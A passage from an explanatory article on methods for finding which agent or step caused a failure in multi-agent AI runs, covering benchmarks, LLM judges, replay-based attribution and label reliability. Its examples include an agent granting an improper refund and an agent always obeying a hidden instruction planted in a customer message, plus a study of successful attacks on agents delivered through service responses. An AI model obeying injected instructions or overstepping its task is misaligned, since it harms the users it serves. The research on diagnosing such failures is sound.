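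Zhang and colleagues then asked the language model GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. It was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5 per cent correct, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. Reading one step at a time gave the best results for naming the step, but the 14.2 per cent it got right was hardly better than the 12 per cent expected by chance. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on steps fell almost to zero.

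Later systems address some of these problems. *SAFARI* gives the judging model tools to search a log that is too long to read at once. *AgenTracer* trains a small model on failures labelled by replaying runs and inserting faults, and reports that this model beats much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18 per cent. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a judge that could execute code and run tests agreed with human labels almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.83 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge classified the kind of failure in software projects, for instance whether the agent or the task itself was at fault, which may be easier than finding the step that caused the failure.

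### Rerunning the agent from the middle

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step by rerunning the agent from that point many times. Each rerun keeps the earlier actions, has the agent choose again at that step, and lets it continue to the end. The step's effect is the drop in the failure rate.

This measure can make harmless early steps look like causes. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides to grant an improper refund, and issues it. Only the decision involves chance, and a fresh decision is wrong half the time. Rerunning the agent from the decision lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.5, but so does rerunning it from the lookup, because the agent then makes the decision again. Rerunning it from the last step changes nothing. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which here is the decision.

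Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive step and Shah chooses the latest, so they can blame different steps for the same failure. Shah's choice also depends on the number of runs. If the agent had a 2 per cent chance of declining to issue the refund at the last step, 20 runs would probably not detect it, but 1,000 would, and the blame would move to that step.

Having the agent choose again also cannot explain an error that it makes every time. If a customer's message contains a hidden instruction that the agent always obeys, choosing again at any step will have no effect. The analyst then has to change something else. Shah's program can force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model.

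Shah uses Shapley values for failures that need two mistakes. In a simulated example, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and the published total implies that each goes wrong in 30 per cent of fresh attempts. Choosing again at the first step lowers the failure rate by 0.91, because the second step is then also redone, and choosing again at the second lowers it by 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, more than the whole failure rate. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 each. Shah checked the estimates only on simulations of this kind, where the right answer is known, and does not cover real tools with side effects.

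A run restored from an intermediate state can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and let a fixed program, with no language model, continue from there. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states omitted the random-number generator's position, and adding it removed every difference.

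The final grades were the same in all these runs, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem. It is unknown whether the problem would change a language model's behaviour. Exact replay may be impossible with models that a company hosts, because their output can vary even at the least random setting. In such cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing the distribution of results from restored and original runs. They add that correcting the record of an error does not undo its effects. If an agent deleted a file by mistake, the file is still missing after the deletion is edited out of the agent's history.

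### Human labels or reruns

Experts often disagree about where a run went wrong. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators' agreement before discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. Discussion can produce a single label, but it doesn't show that correcting the chosen step would have made the run succeed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) evaluates judges from several perspectives, without assuming that each failure has one correct explanation.

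Reading finished runs can also lead one to mistake a common feature for a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks on agents and found that 84.9 per cent had arrived through the responses of online services. However, 84.6 per cent of the test tasks delivered the attack that way, so the high share does not show that agents are especially weak at handling such responses.

*Who&When Pro* creates its own failures, so labelling them doesn't require expert judgement. It replays the first part of a successful run, inserts one error, and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failures with known starting points, which makes the labels much more reliable than those based on reading logs. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and runs with one inserted error are a poor test for failures with several causes.

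A faithful rerun is the better standard for judging whether a failure depended on a step, because that question is counterfactual. But a rerun cannot determine whether the step was a mistake. Suppose an agent chooses between two equally reputable websites and picks the one with an outdated figure. Choosing again would often prevent the failure, so the choice has a high PN, yet an expert reading the log would find nothing wrong with it. A developer who changed how the agent chooses websites because of that score would be responding to bad luck rather than a mistake.
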